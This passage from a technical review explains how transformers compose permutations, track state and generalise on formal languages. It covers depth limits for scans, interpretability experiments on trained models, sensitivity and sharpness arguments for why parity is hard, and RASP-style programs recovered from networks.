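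In general, layer $l$ attends $2^{l-1}$ places back, so each layer doubles the stretch of input that a position covers. A hundred permutations need seven layers and a thousand need ten. The intermediate results represent the joint effects of permutations, not states. After layer 1, for example, position 4 holds ACB, which is the joint effect of the last two permutations, but the objects are never in that arrangement.

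Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer that uses a scan has to learn the composition table separately in each layer, because its layers don't share weights. The table has 36 entries for three objects and 14,400 for five. Longer strings need layers that shorter ones don't, which may be part of the reason Ebrahimi and colleagues found that data from one length help a transformer so little with others.

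### Shortcuts of constant depth

Some automata need no extra depth for longer strings. Parity, for example, takes a single layer. Attention with equal weights averages the symbols so far, which gives the proportion of ones, and the feed-forward network uses this to determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. The network treats each possible count separately, so its width has to grow with the length of the string unless its units compute a periodic function.

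Permutations of three objects take two counters, one feeding the other. Let $r$ be the rotation BCA and $s$ the swap BAC. Any of the six permutations is $k$ rotations followed by $e$ swaps, with $k$ equal to 0, 1 or 2 and $e$ equal to 0 or 1. Doing a swap and then a rotation has the same effect as rotating the other way and then swapping. One can therefore move all the rotations to the front, changing the sign of each one that passes an odd number of swaps:

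$$k = \sum_t (-1)^{e_1 + \dots + e_{t-1}}\, k_t \bmod 3, \qquad e = \sum_t e_t \bmod 2$$

A network can count the swaps before each position, then add up the rotations, negating those that come after an odd number of swaps. Neither step needs more layers for longer strings. In the example, the pairs $(k_t, e_t)$ are (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The signed sum is 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 0 and the number of swaps is odd, which again gives BAC.

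Liu and colleagues generalise this with a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It shows that every finite automaton can be factored into a cascade of simple ones, where each reads the input together with the states of those before it. If the only factors are counters modulo some number and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite, the automaton is called solvable, and a transformer can simulate it with a depth that does not depend on the length of the string. The depth does grow with the number of states, and the width can be exponential in that number or worse, so the result has little practical use for large automata. Some automata can be simulated by much smaller transformers. For a marker that moves left or right along a line and stops at the ends, two layers are enough however long the line is, because attention can find the last time the marker reached an end.

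Permutations of up to four objects are solvable. With five, the even permutations (those made of an even number of swaps) form a group of 60 that does not break down into counters. Whether a constant-depth shortcut exists then depends on how two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are related. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by the fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits that can simulate S4 and Mamba. NC¹ contains those solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but whose gates take only two inputs each. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and numbers of about $\log T$ bits can solve only problems in TC⁰. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer can compose these permutations at every length. The limit on S4 and Mamba depends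 on the same unproved conjecture.

The limit also applies outside abstract algebra. Merrill and colleagues encode the problem in chess, where a rook and four queens represent the five objects and a sequence of twelve legal moves swaps two of them. A network that could track the board through any list of moves, each written as a starting square and a target square, could therefore also compose the permutations.

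But these theorems concern strings of unlimited length. Twelve layers could in principle cover 4,096 permutations by scanning, so the theory doesn't rule out success at the lengths used in most experiments. It predicts that the depth a network needs will grow with length, as Merrill and colleagues observed.

The theory also depends on how one idealises attention. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* considers transformers whose attention averages equally over the best-matching positions and whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, these transformers can simulate exactly the solvable finite automata, with one network for all lengths, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed a different network for each length. Transformers with softmax attention and fixed precision everywhere except inside the attention sum are much weaker.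 They can simulate only some of the automata in which repeating the same update eventually stops changing the state. They therefore cannot compute parity, because each additional one in the input flips the state.

### Whether training finds a shortcut

Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers, similar in design to GPT-2, on 19 automata. The strings had 100 random symbols, and the network had to give the automaton's state at every position. It was trained on at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible, so it could not succeed by memorising them. For every automaton, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same length. More complex automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued, so the best run shows that training can find a solution but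 is weaker evidence that it usually does.

These networks must have used some kind of shortcut, since none had anything like 100 layers, but it is harder to find out which kind. For the marker on a line, some attention heads picked out the most recent visit to either end, as in the two-layer construction. For parity, the evidence is behavioural. Half the symbols in training were ones, and accuracy dropped when the test strings had a different proportion, most of all on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd would fail in this way, whereas the total would not affect a network that flips a bit. An LSTM stayed perfect on the same strings. This supports the suggestion that attention favours counting and recurrence favours flipping, though Liu and colleagues did not locate the count inside the network.

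The transformers also failed on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position codes during training, so that the large values were already familiar, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Unfamiliar position codes, which Delétang and colleagues blamed for such failures, are therefore only part of the cause. Liu and colleagues got transformers to generalise to longer strings by having them write out each state in turn, as in chain of thought, and making attention favour recent symbols.

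Whether transformers learn to track state also depends on the labels. When Liu and colleagues hid more of the intermediate states for permutations of five objects, transformers began to fail while LSTMs did not. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* trained transformers with 275 million weights on lists of 8 to 256 variable assignments. When the lists included swaps between variables, the transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Missing intermediate states may explain this failure too, since the training text gave the variables' values only at the end of the list. Depth seems a less likely cause, because a scan over 256 updates takes about eight layers, fewer than transformers of this size usually have.

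### Four candidate algorithms and their signatures

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) first worked out what each candidate algorithm should look like inside a trained transformer, so that they could tell which one it used. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, on a million sequences of 100 permutations, keeping a tenth of them for analysis. The permutations rearranged three objects in one version of the task and five in another. After each permutation, the model had to give the current arrangement.

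Their main test, prefix patching, uses an original sequence and an altered copy that differs only in the first permutation, so the two end in different arrangements. The experimenters run the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer they replace the activations at positions 1 to $t$ with those from the original. If the final answer changes back to the original one, the restored positions still held information about the first permutation that had not yet reached the last position. Repeating this for every layer and every $t$ shows how far along the sequence that information has travelled by each layer.

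In the scan over four permutations, restoring position 1 is enough at the input. After layer 1, restoring position 1 alone has no effect. The restored prefix must include position 2, because the last position reads from it in layer 2. After layer 2, the last position already holds all the required information, so only restoring that position has an effect.

Li and colleagues compared four algorithms. They also trained linear probes at every layer to read off the current arrangement and its parity (whether producing it takes an odd or even number of swaps).

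| Algorithm | Prefix that must be restored | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one more permutation per layer | one position longer at each layer | accuracy rises in a straight line with depth | the same, or no improvement |
| Parallel: all permutations in a fixed number of layers | any prefix works up to a certain layer, and none after it | perfect after that layer | perfect after that layer |
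| Associative: the scan | doubles at each layer | accuracy doubles at each layer | the same, or no improvement |
| Parity-associative: parity early, the rest by a scan | doubles at each layer, but beyond the early layers this restores everything except parity | accuracy doubles at each layer | perfect after a few layers |

The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity, which needs no scan. A sequence's parity depends only on how many of its permutations are odd, and attention can count these in a few layers. In the example, three of the four permutations are odd, so the final arrangement must be ACB, BAC or CBA. The scan then only has to choose among these three. With five objects, parity reduces 120 possibilities to 60, but composing even permutations alone is as hard as the full problem. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to solve the task this way.

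### Two mechanisms in trained transformers

With both three and five objects, every trained model analysed showed the signature of either the associative algorithm or the parity-associative algorithm. The patching results and the probes always indicated the same algorithm for each model. No model showed signs of the sequential or the parallel algorithm.

None of the models had enough layers to apply 100 permutations one by one, so the absence of step-by-step simulation is not surprising. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative because, for three objects, that algorithm is the two counters, which would need only a few layers. Training still led to a scan, so what transformers can express does not explain this result.

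Other evidence fits the two groups. In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd than to even permutations at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, whereas in an associative model no head did so at more than about 3 per cent. After roughly the second layer, a probe on a parity-associative model gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as we would expect if the model had computed only the parity, which leaves three of the six arrangements possible. Near the model's last layer, the representations of the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the odd ones at one end and the even ones at the other. The pairing of odd and even arrangements at opposite corners varied from run to run.

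Li and colleagues caution that the signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so a different mechanism could produce the same patterns. Attention in the associative models formed trees, with connections reaching further back in later layers, but the trees had redundant and crossing branches. The scan is probably a simplified description of what the models do.

The mechanism a model uses affects how well it handles longer sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Associative models generally remained accurate for longer, and began to get the arrangement and its parity wrong at the same length. In the parity-associative models, the arrangement failed first while the parity was still correct, which suggests that the scan is the weak part. In a separate experiment,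 Li and colleagues trained five models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. After training on 25, all five were accurate at that length, but only those that went on to use the associative algorithm were already accurate at 50.

### What decides between them

Two copies of the same pretrained model could learn different mechanisms when only the order of the training data differed. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement improved together. The others learned parity for all 100 positions before they made much progress on the arrangement. Because this difference appeared early in training, Li and colleagues could classify models after 10,000 steps. They compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with and without pretraining, using up to 12 data orders.

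Model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from random weights. The two families differ in how they encode position, whether attention and feed-forward networks run in sequence or in parallel, and whether the input and output share embeddings. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

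Training on an intermediate task first could determine which algorithm a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to report only the parity of each sequence, the models went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Even pretrained Pythia models did so, though they otherwise favoured the associative algorithm. To induce the associative algorithm instead, Li and colleagues trained randomly initialised models to predict the next symbol in artificial documents made of the six permutations. Each document mixed up to four "topics", and each topic used some permutations far more than others. Models trained on these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect, so practice with the symbols was not enough. It is unclear why learning which permutations occur together should favour the associative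 algorithm.

The architecture therefore narrowed the options but did not fully determine which one a model learned. The limit on depth ruled out one update per layer, and something about attention and its training made a scan more likely than the two counters. Whether a given model used parity depended on its starting weights, its earlier training and the order of its data. Finer details of the architecture also seem to have affected which solution was more likely, since GPT-2 and Pythia models behaved differently when trained from random starting weights.

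### Recurrences whose past values are visible

In the permutation task, the network never sees the earlier arrangements. Often, though, a text states the intermediate values, and a transformer can look them up. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers owe much of their success to turning state tracking into retrieval of this kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, studied a case where several retrieval rules give the same answer. Each number in their sequences is a fixed combination of earlier ones modulo 127, for example

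$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$$

Subtracting the same equation for $q_{t-1}$ gives

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$$

The new formula has two terms instead of three but uses numbers from further back in the sequence. It can predict the fifth and later numbers but not the fourth, so it has a delay of one. Chen and colleagues also call such formulas shortcuts, although these formulas save terms rather than layers. Other three-term recurrences have shortcuts with longer delays.

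Both formulas are correct on any valid sequence, so accuracy on such sequences does not show which one a network uses. Chen and colleagues instead gave trained networks random numbers that followed no recurrence, and solved for the coefficients that reproduced the networks' output. Their transformers had two layers of width 1,024. With a delay of three, the networks readily learned the shortcut and struggled with the original formula. With delays of five and seven, they learned the shortcut first and the original later, and with delays of nine and thirteen they learned the original directly. Chen and colleagues then gave the first prediction, which the shortcut cannot make, 40 times its usual weight in the objective. For a recurrence with a delay of one, the network now used the original formula at every position, with the same architecture and data, but it learned later positions more slowly.

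When some values are hidden, a network can again either work step by step or compose updates. Suppose each number is the sum of the previous two, and $q_8$ is hidden. To predict $q_9$, a network could compute $q_8$ and add it to $q_7$, or it could use $q_9 = 2q_7 + q_6$, which combines the two updates. For three patterns of hidden values, Chen and colleagues recovered formulas that drew directly on visible values further back, and these matched the networks' output on 90 to 99 per cent of random inputs. Adding layers helped when up to eight values in a row were hidden, but so did making a two-layer network wider, presumably because a wider network could store more of these formulas.

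Runs with the same architecture differed here too. In one experiment, a tag before each number indicated which of two rules to apply. Four networks trained with every value visible always applied the indicated rule to the last two numbers, even in random sequences. Of four trained with a tenth of the values hidden, two did the same. The other two followed one rule perfectly, but their outputs matched the other rule, simple addition, on only 29 per cent of random inputs for one network and 59 per cent for the other, so they must have been using something besides the last two numbers.

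Without tags, the network has to infer the rule from the sequence itself, and its success depended heavily on how it was trained. Chen and colleagues prove that two layers can handle any fixed set of rules. By their formula, a width of 16 is enough for four two-term rules in a slightly simplified transformer. Yet when they trained networks on four rules at once, even those with twelve layers or a width of 4,096 fitted the training data but stayed near chance on new sequences. The obstacle was training rather than expressivity, because when they introduced the rules one at a time, a network of width 1,024 learned five rules with two layers and ten with four.

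## Which functions attention favours: sensitivity and program length

Transformers can express parity, but training rarely leads them to a solution that works on long strings. Expressivity alone therefore cannot predict which languages they learn. Two theories start instead from how attention works. They concern how strongly a function's output depends on single symbols, and how short a program can compute the function using only operations that attention and feed-forward networks carry out easily.

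### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a binary string $x$ is the number of positions where flipping the digit changes the output. Its average over all strings of length $n$ is

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with the $i$-th digit flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average is $n$. For "the first symbol is 1", only one flip matters, so it is 1. For majority with odd $n$, flipping a digit matters only when the other $n-1$ digits split evenly between ones and zeros. Multiplying the probability of an even split by the number of digits gives

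$$as_n(\text{majority}) = n \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} 2^{-(n-1)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

| Function | Average sensitivity | $n = 3$ | $n = 101$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| A random function | about $n/2$ | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Parity | $n$ | 3 | 101 |

The differences between these functions are small on short strings and very large on long ones.

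Average sensitivity also reflects how many digits a function combines at once. If we write the digits as +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of digits, and a product of $k$ digits is the parity of those $k$. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the identity

$$as_n(f) = \sum_{P} \lambda_P^2 \, |P|$$

where $P$ runs over sets of positions and $\lambda_P$ is the weight of the corresponding product. A function with outputs of ±1 is sensitive when most of its weight lies on products of many digits. The identity connects sensitivity to earlier evidence that transformers generalise towards functions of low degree, whose products involve few digits.

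### Why one symbol's influence shrinks with length

Suppose that a network's weights keep every attention score between $-B$ and $B$. The softmax formula then limits the share of attention that any symbol can receive:

$$\alpha_{j} \le \frac{e^{B}}{n e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

With $B = 1$ and 1,000 symbols, no symbol gets more than 0.74 per cent of the attention. Flipping a digit changes its own value vector, which contributes at most this share to the average. It also changes the common denominator of all the shares, but again only by an amount proportional to $1/n$. Later layers can multiply the difference, but without layer normalisation the multiplier doesn't grow with the length of the string.

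Michael Hahn published a result of this kind in 2020. As Hahn and Rofin restate it, flipping one digit changes a transformer's output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$, if the network has no layer normalisation. Any single flip reverses the parity of a string, so a fixed network of this kind cannot keep odd and even strings clearly apart as they get longer.

But the same bound applies to "the first symbol is 1", which transformers learn easily. Real transformers can avoid the bound in two ways. First, their attention scores can grow with length. If the first symbol has score $s$ and all others have score 0, the first symbol receives half the attention when $s = \ln(n-1)$, which is 4.6 for 100 symbols and 6.9 for 1,000. This growth is enough for functions that depend on a few symbols. Second, layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its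 components, which can enlarge a tiny difference. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used layer normalisation to construct a transformer that computes parity at every length, but they could not get ordinary training to find such a solution.

### Why parity lies in sharp minima

Suppose attention averages the digits of a binary string, which gives the proportion of ones. To compute parity for strings of 100 digits, the network must give opposite answers for proportions of 0.50 and 0.51, and again for 0.51 and 0.52. The rest of the network must therefore compute a function whose output switches 100 times as the proportion rises from 0 to 1. A slight change in the weights shifts this function and makes many answers wrong. Majority needs only one threshold, at 0.5, so a slight shift affects only strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros.

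Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer faces a version of this problem, whichever way it computes parity. They first show that sensitivity requires large weights or strong amplification by layer normalisation:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\right] \ge \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

$C$ depends on the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, and the blowup measures how much the normalisation steps amplify differences. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so at least one factor on the left must also grow. For majority and "first symbol is 1", the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

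Strong amplification makes a network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho} \left( T_{\theta + \Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \right)^2$$

For a network with outputs of ±1, $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$, where $d$ is more than 12 times $L$, they prove that

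$$\lim_{\rho \to 0} \liminf_{n \to \infty} L_{\rho,n} \ge \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{as_n(f)}{n} - L e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term is small in wide networks. The ratio $as_n(f)/n$ is 1 for parity but approaches 0 for majority and "first symbol is 1". Replacing every answer of ±1 with 0 would give an average squared change of 1. So a typical change to the weights of any fixed size, however small, ruins a parity network on long enough strings. A network that learned parity on short strings would need exactly the right weights to remain correct at every length.

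The theorem describes the loss surface around a solution, not the path training takes. It also concerns very long strings and transformers whose attention covers later positions as well as earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin therefore trained transformers on shorter strings of 4 to 30 digits, with ten runs for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and "first symbol is 1", it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful parity runs on 25 digits, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to learn, so these results describe the solutions, not how often training finds them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument to functions between these extremes, linking higher degree to larger weights and a more sharply curved loss.

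### Untrained and trained transformers against LSTMs

If sensitive functions occupy only a small region of weight space, random weights should rarely produce them. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, before Hahn and Rofin proved a theorem to explain it. They drew the weights of transformers and LSTMs at random and measured the fraction of single-bit flips in the input that changed the output. This fraction is about one half for a random function and 1 for parity.

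When weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs did so much less often. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, though transformers still had less. The sensitivity of random transformers fell as strings got longer, as the $1/n$ argument suggests, but the sensitivity of random LSTMs stayed high even at 200 digits.

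Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for parity itself among random networks. Parity is one of $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible functions on strings of five bits. About one in 30,000 of the 10 million random LSTMs they sampled computed it, but none of 10 million random transformers did.

A difference between untrained networks may disappear during training, so the researchers trained both architectures on sets of 1,000 random strings of 40 digits with random labels until they made no errors on those strings. Both started with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones, but the transformers' final functions were much less sensitive. Because the labels followed no rule, the training data doesn't explain why the two architectures treated new strings differently.

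Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to sharpness. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and then had the networks label all 1,024. The networks' labelling was less sensitive than the original function. They then trained new transformers on all the strings, using either the original labels or the networks' labels, and those that learned the less sensitive labelling had flatter minima.

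Low sensitivity might also help transformers where LSTMs fail. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared ordinary parity with sparse parity, which depends on only a few fixed positions. With 40 digits and 30,000 training strings, the results were as follows:

| Task | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 digits | 40 | struggled to learn it | generalised well |
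| Parity of 4 fixed digits | 4 | generalised well | perfect on training strings, near chance on new ones |

Transformers could learn the sparse task from as few as 2,500 examples, and with larger training sets they tolerated wrong labels on up to 20 per cent of strings. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain this success. An LSTM that works like an automaton would need to track its position in the string as well as the parity, which takes many more states than ordinary parity. Yet giving the LSTMs position codes did not help them, so the reason for their failure is unclear. At lengths up to 20, both architectures learned both tasks. They also performed about equally on versions of the sparse tasks with varying string lengths.

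The bias can also hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained networks on strings whose digits had been corrupted by noise. LSTMs generally failed to recover the true function, and transformers recovered only some functions. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their preference for low sensitivity. If noise flips each digit with probability $p$, it multiplies the contribution of a product of $k$ digits by $(1-2p)^k$. The best prediction from noisy strings can therefore be less sensitive than the true function, and a network biased towards low sensitivity may learn that prediction instead.

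### How intermediate steps lower sensitivity

A network that writes out the running parity after each digit only has to combine its last answer with the next digit. Each prediction then depends on two symbols, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that for every finite automaton, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded if the network writes out each state. When they trained transformers this way on parity, sharpness remained low even at lengths of about 300.

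This helps explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers needed much less data with chain of thought than with step-aligned supervision, where the twentieth total still depends on all twenty numbers. But the same transformers failed on longer sequences even with chain of thought, so low sensitivity was not enough for length generalisation. Sensitivity doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right input symbol at each step.

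### RASP, RASP-L and C-RASP

The other theory describes functions by the programs that compute them. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021 as a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A program starts with two built-in sequences, the symbols of the string and their position numbers. "Select" compares positions and decides which ones to attend to, and "aggregate" averages a sequence over the selected positions. Elementwise operations apply a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. A program for majority takes three lines:

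```
ones     = 1 where the symbol is 1, otherwise 0
share    = average of ones over all positions so far
majority = (share > 1/2)
```

On 11010 the final share is 3/5, so the answer is yes. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a compiler can turn RASP programs into transformer weights. A RASP program for a task is therefore a constructive proof that some transformer can do it.

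Parity also has a short program in RASP, which calculates the number of ones from their share of the input and checks whether that number is odd. Hahn and Rofin cite this program as evidence that RASP overestimates what transformers learn. RASP counts any elementwise function as one step, even the alternating function that makes parity hard for a real network.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed a restricted version of the language, RASP-L, in 2023. It is meant to contain only operations that transformers learn easily, and it limits arithmetic on position numbers in particular. Zhou and colleagues suggest that parity may have no RASP-L program, but the exact power of RASP-L is not well understood.

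C-RASP, or counting RASP, has a precise definition. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024. Its basic properties state which symbol stands at a position. A program can combine properties with "and", "or" and "not", or count how many positions so far have a property. It can also define a new property by comparing counts:

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \, \#[j \le i]\, P_k(j) \ge 0$$

Here $P_k$ are earlier properties, $\lambda_k$ are fixed integers, and $\#[j \le i]\,P_k(j)$ is the number of positions up to $i$ that have property $P_k$. Majority takes one comparison, which checks whether the number of ones minus the number of zeros is greater than zero.

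We can show that no C-RASP program computes parity by induction on the lines of the program, using the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on. The basic properties never change on these strings. If the earlier properties in the program eventually stop changing as we add ones, then so does any logical combination of them, and each count eventually either stays the same or goes up by 1 with every symbol. Any fixed linear combination of counts then eventually changes by the same amount at each step, so whether it is at least zero also eventually stops changing. Every property in the program therefore eventually stops changing, so none can compute parity, which changes with every added 1.

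A program that could also test whether a position is even would get these strings right. It would still fail on 10, 1010, 101010 and so on, because each ends at an even position and the same argument applies as we add pairs. If the program can test for longer cycles of positions, we can make it fail by putting more zeros between the ones.

### The length-generalisation conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that if a short program computes a task correctly at every length, a transformer trained on short strings will tend to generalise to longer ones. The idea is that such a program is a simple solution that fits the training strings and works unchanged on longer ones. Whether a program is short depends on which operations the language allows in one step, so the conjecture is only as precise as the choice of language.

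In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues formalised and proved part of this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) summarises the result as showing that transformers can learn C-RASP languages from finite training data and generalise to longer strings. The theorem assumes sufficiently long training strings and an idealised learner that, among the transformers that fit all the shorter strings, chooses one that minimises a penalty on its weights. It therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right network, or that training on strings of up to 50 symbols is enough.

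The theorem applies to transformers with absolute position codes, where each position has its own learned vector. Experimenters start each training string at a random position so that the network also learns the codes for later positions. The theory also lets programs use position in two restricted ways, by referring to nearby positions, such as the previous one, or by testing for a repeating pattern, such as every second position.

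Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, claim that absolute position codes make length generalisation impossible, and they use no position codes. But Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained transformers with absolute codes and random starting positions to sort lists of up to 50 numbers, and their best network was fully accurate on lists of 101 to 150. The theory also fits the failures that remained when Liu and colleagues shifted positions at random, because several of their automata require parity or similar counting.

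### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Good performance on long strings does not show that a network has learned a short program. Huang and colleagues tested this directly by translating trained transformers back into a version of RASP. Their method has two stages:

1. They rewrite the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This translation is exact if each layer normalisation step can be replaced by a linear operation.
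2. They replace parts of the program with constants and keep only the parts that affect the output. Where possible, they also replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "select the previous position". They count the recovery as successful if the final program makes the same predictions as the network at every relevant position on at least 90 per cent of strings.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the first stage produced 56 lines for a one-layer network and more than 16 million for a four-layer one. The second stage reduced both programs to the same three lines, which average the symbols into a table of frequencies and choose the largest.

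The program for brackets of one type with nesting depth at most four shows how averaging can replace counting. The network attends equally to a start marker and every bracket so far. After "(()", the marker has 1/4 of the attention, opening brackets have 2/4 and closing brackets have 1/4. The marker appears once, so its share represents a count of one. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows another opening bracket while this difference is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket while it is above zero, and the end of the string when it is zero.

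Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. They kept the networks that generalised best for each task, and counted at least 90 per cent accuracy at 101 to 150 symbols as length generalisation:

| Kind of task | Generalised to longer strings | Program recovered from these | Did not generalise | Program recovered from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
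| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks on which models did not generalise were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Two of the three failed languages involve counting ones modulo 2 or comparing zeros and ones modulo 3.

The link between generalisation and recovery was weaker when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and the method recovered programs from 56, but they were not all the same networks. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, the method recovered two programs although no network generalised. On copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all ten networks generalised but the method recovered only seven programs. Only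 one in ten networks generalised on the task of writing out all the numbers between two given ones, so even when a short program exists, training may not usually find it.

A failed recovery is also hard to interpret. The programs had to match the networks at lengths up to 150, where a network that does not generalise may behave erratically. When Huang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on six such networks, using only strings of up to 50 symbols, where the networks were almost perfect, the results improved for three of the six. The method also assumes that layer normalisation is nearly linear. According to Hahn and Rofin, sensitive functions need large weights or strong amplification by layer normalisation, and that amplification is not linear. The method may therefore rule out some mechanisms that parity needs. Recovery also failed for five of the fourteen networks that generalised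 on regular languages, because they relied on nonlinear normalisation.

### Testing both theories

Both theories correctly predict that majority is easy for transformers and parity is hard, but their predictions differ on other tasks. The accuracies below are for the best network that Huang and colleagues trained on each task. For the languages, a network had to predict all the legal next symbols at every position in the string.

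| Task | Average sensitivity | C-RASP program | Accuracy at 101–150 symbols | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ | yes | 100% | yes |
| Parity | $n$ | no | 63% | no |
| One type of bracket, depth at most 4 | near 0 | yes | 98% | yes |
| Strings of a's of even length | not defined | yes, with position tests | 100% | yes |
| Last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | small constant | no | 100% | no |
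| Copying with repeated symbols | 1 per output symbol | no | 0% | no |

Copying supports the program theory over the sensitivity theory. Each output symbol depends on only one input symbol, so sensitivity doesn't predict failure. But a C-RASP program keeps only a fixed number of counts, so, like a counter machine, it can distinguish only polynomially many strings of length $n$, far fewer than the $2^n$ binary strings it might have to copy. When no symbol repeats, an induction head is enough, and Huang and colleagues recovered exactly this program. When symbols repeat, the induction head's rule is ambiguous because the current symbol may have occurred in several places.

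The language in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 seems to support sensitivity as the explanation, since the network generalised perfectly even though the language has no C-RASP program. But this result may only reflect the choice of test strings. Huang and colleagues did not design any especially hard ones, and earlier research had found that transformers struggle to learn this language perfectly. A string ending in a long run of 2s would be a better test, because the network would have to ignore many recent symbols.

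Neither theory explains why the transformers trained by Butoi and colleagues had trouble recognising repetitions of 01. Almost all random strings are outside this language, so its average sensitivity is close to zero. A C-RASP program only has to check that the number of zeros minus the number of ones is always 0 or 1, and that it is 0 at the end. Huang and colleagues' transformer was perfect on repetitions of 10, but it was trained on strings in the language to predict which symbols could come next, and never had to reject a string that was almost in the language. The theories do not take such differences in training into account.

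Another possible measure is the time an algorithm takes. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) trained transformers on small problems and then allowed a few extra examples as the problems grew. The networks succeeded at sorting and finding earlier occurrences of a symbol, but not at parsing context-free languages, finding shortest paths or computing maximum flows through a network. Davidovich and Ringel prove that, under certain assumptions, very wide transformers cannot learn tasks that require more than roughly $T^2$ steps for inputs of size $T$. This bound accounts for the failure on parsing, but it does not rule out the shortest-path and flow problems, or parity, which takes only about $T$ steps.

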